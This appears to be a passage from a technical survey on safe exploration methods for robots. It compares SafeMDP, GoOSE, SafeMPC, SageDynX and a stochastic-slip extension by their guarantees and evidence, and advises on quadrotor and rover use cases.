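SafeMDP, GoOSE and SageMPC all assume that the robot ends up where it intended to go. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for robots that skid or push unfamiliar objects. The robot doesn't know which places are safe, but it knows the probabilities of each move's possible outcomes.

On a grid, their algorithm changes GoOSE's return test. From each accepted cell, some action must have a chance of bringing the robot closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it out of the accepted cells. The robot may need many attempts, but it eventually returns with probability one. Every cell where it might land on the way to a measurement must also pass this test. This keeps the robot from getting stuck but doesn't prove that exploration will be complete.

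The comparison used 80 trials on simulated terrain where the robot made the intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The proposed algorithm reached the goal every time without violating the safety limit. GoOSE, modified to check its next step and replan, violated the limit in 65% of trials.

The continuous-space version drops the return test and checks only that the robot is likely to land somewhere safe. Over 425 runs, it reached the goal 70% of the time and violated the limit 7% of the time, compared with 42% and 50% for GoOSE. However, the simulated robot has no momentum. With momentum, this check is not enough, because a car driving at a wall can be in a safe position at the next step and still be moving too fast to stop.

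The same approach worked on a real robot arm that had to push past cans of different weights without tipping them too far. It succeeded in two arrangements of the cans in which an arm that went straight to its goal knocked them over.

### The methods side by side

In this table, B is a bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm. The guarantees listed are those proved in the theorems. Most of the experiments used a fixed β, so they didn't fully meet the theorems' conditions.

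| Method | Unknown | Space | Safety guarantee | Exploration guarantee | Required in advance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability with a learned bound | Disturbance | Continuous; grid for V | Safe if the bound holds on one suitable level of V | None | Known part of the model, constraint | Real quadrotor |
| SafeMPC | Disturbance | Continuous | Safe at all times with probability 1 − δ | None | Constraint, terminal set, backup controller, B, Lipschitz constants | Simulation |
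| Berkenkamp's Lyapunov method | Disturbance | Grid of states and actions | Stays in the region of attraction with probability 1 − δ | Complete for the given grid and Lyapunov function | Lyapunov function, safe policy, B, Lipschitz constants | Simulation |
| SafeMDP | Constraint | Finite cells | Safe at all times with probability 1 − δ | Complete to accuracy ε | Exact moves, safe start, B, Lipschitz constant | Simulation on Mars maps |
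| GoOSE | Constraint | Finite cells | As SafeMDP | As far as the task requires | As SafeMDP | Simulation on Mars maps |
| SageMPC | Constraint | Continuous | Safe at all times with probability 1 − δ | Complete to accuracy ε, or as far as the task requires | Exact dynamics, safe region, B | Simulation |
| SageDynX and its exploration-only version | Dynamics | Continuous | Safe at all times with probability 1 − δ | All connected safe policies, or as far as the task requires | Constraint, safe region, B, Lipschitz constants, noise limit | Simulation |
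| Safe Stochastic Explorer, grid version | Constraint | Finite cells | Safe with high probability despite random moves | None, but the robot can always return | Probabilities of all moves, safe start, B | Simulation |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, continuous version | Constraint | Continuous | Approximate, for each step | None | Distribution of the noise, safe start | Simulation and robot arm |

The papers behind this table include direct tests of GoOSE against SafeMDP and of Safe Stochastic Explorer against GoOSE. They include no tests of reachability against SafeMPC, or of either against SageDynX. The closest comparison is the simulated lane change, which tested SafeMPC's predictions against those of a later method but did not compare the controllers.

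### A quadrotor in unknown wind

When a quadrotor flies in a room, the positions of the walls are known, but the effect of the wind on its motion is not. The unknown part is in the dynamics, so SafeMDP, GoOSE and SageMPC don't apply.

If the drone only has to learn to control its altitude, reachability with an online check is the best choice. Two or three state variables fit easily on a grid, and the method has worked on a real drone, even when a fan changed the wind mid-flight.

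For flight in three dimensions, reachability analysis requires either splitting the system near hover or approximating V with a neural network. SafeMPC avoids the grid, but the engineer has to find a region around hover where the backup controller can keep the vehicle in any plausible wind.

If the drone has to learn everything about the wind that it safely can, the method behind SageDynX is the only one in the table that offers a suitable guarantee without needing a grid or resets. It requires the wind to form a fixed pattern, such as the draught from a vent. Gusts count as noise, and the stronger the noise, the less the drone can learn.

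### A rover on unmapped ground

An engineer can usually predict how a slow rover will respond to a command, but not which slopes it can cross, so the constraint is unknown. Both the HJI calculation and SafeMPC need a constraint set before they can start. The engineer could supply one by treating all unmapped ground as forbidden, but then the rover would never explore it.

On firm ground, GoOSE suits a rover that can turn on the spot and has to reach a particular place. SafeMDP suits the same rover if it has to map the whole area instead. A vehicle with a wide turning circle needs SageMPC, which plans curves the vehicle can drive.

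On sand or ice, the grid version of Safe Stochastic Explorer is the better choice if we know how often the wheels slip and where the rover ends up when they do. Otherwise, both the dynamics and the constraint are unknown, and none of the theorems in the table applies.

An engineer can then assume more slip than is likely, but this can lower the success rate. When Shinde and colleagues assumed slightly more randomness in their simulated object-pushing task, the number of runs with an unsafe tilt fell from two in 55 to none, while the success rate dropped from 82% to 76%.
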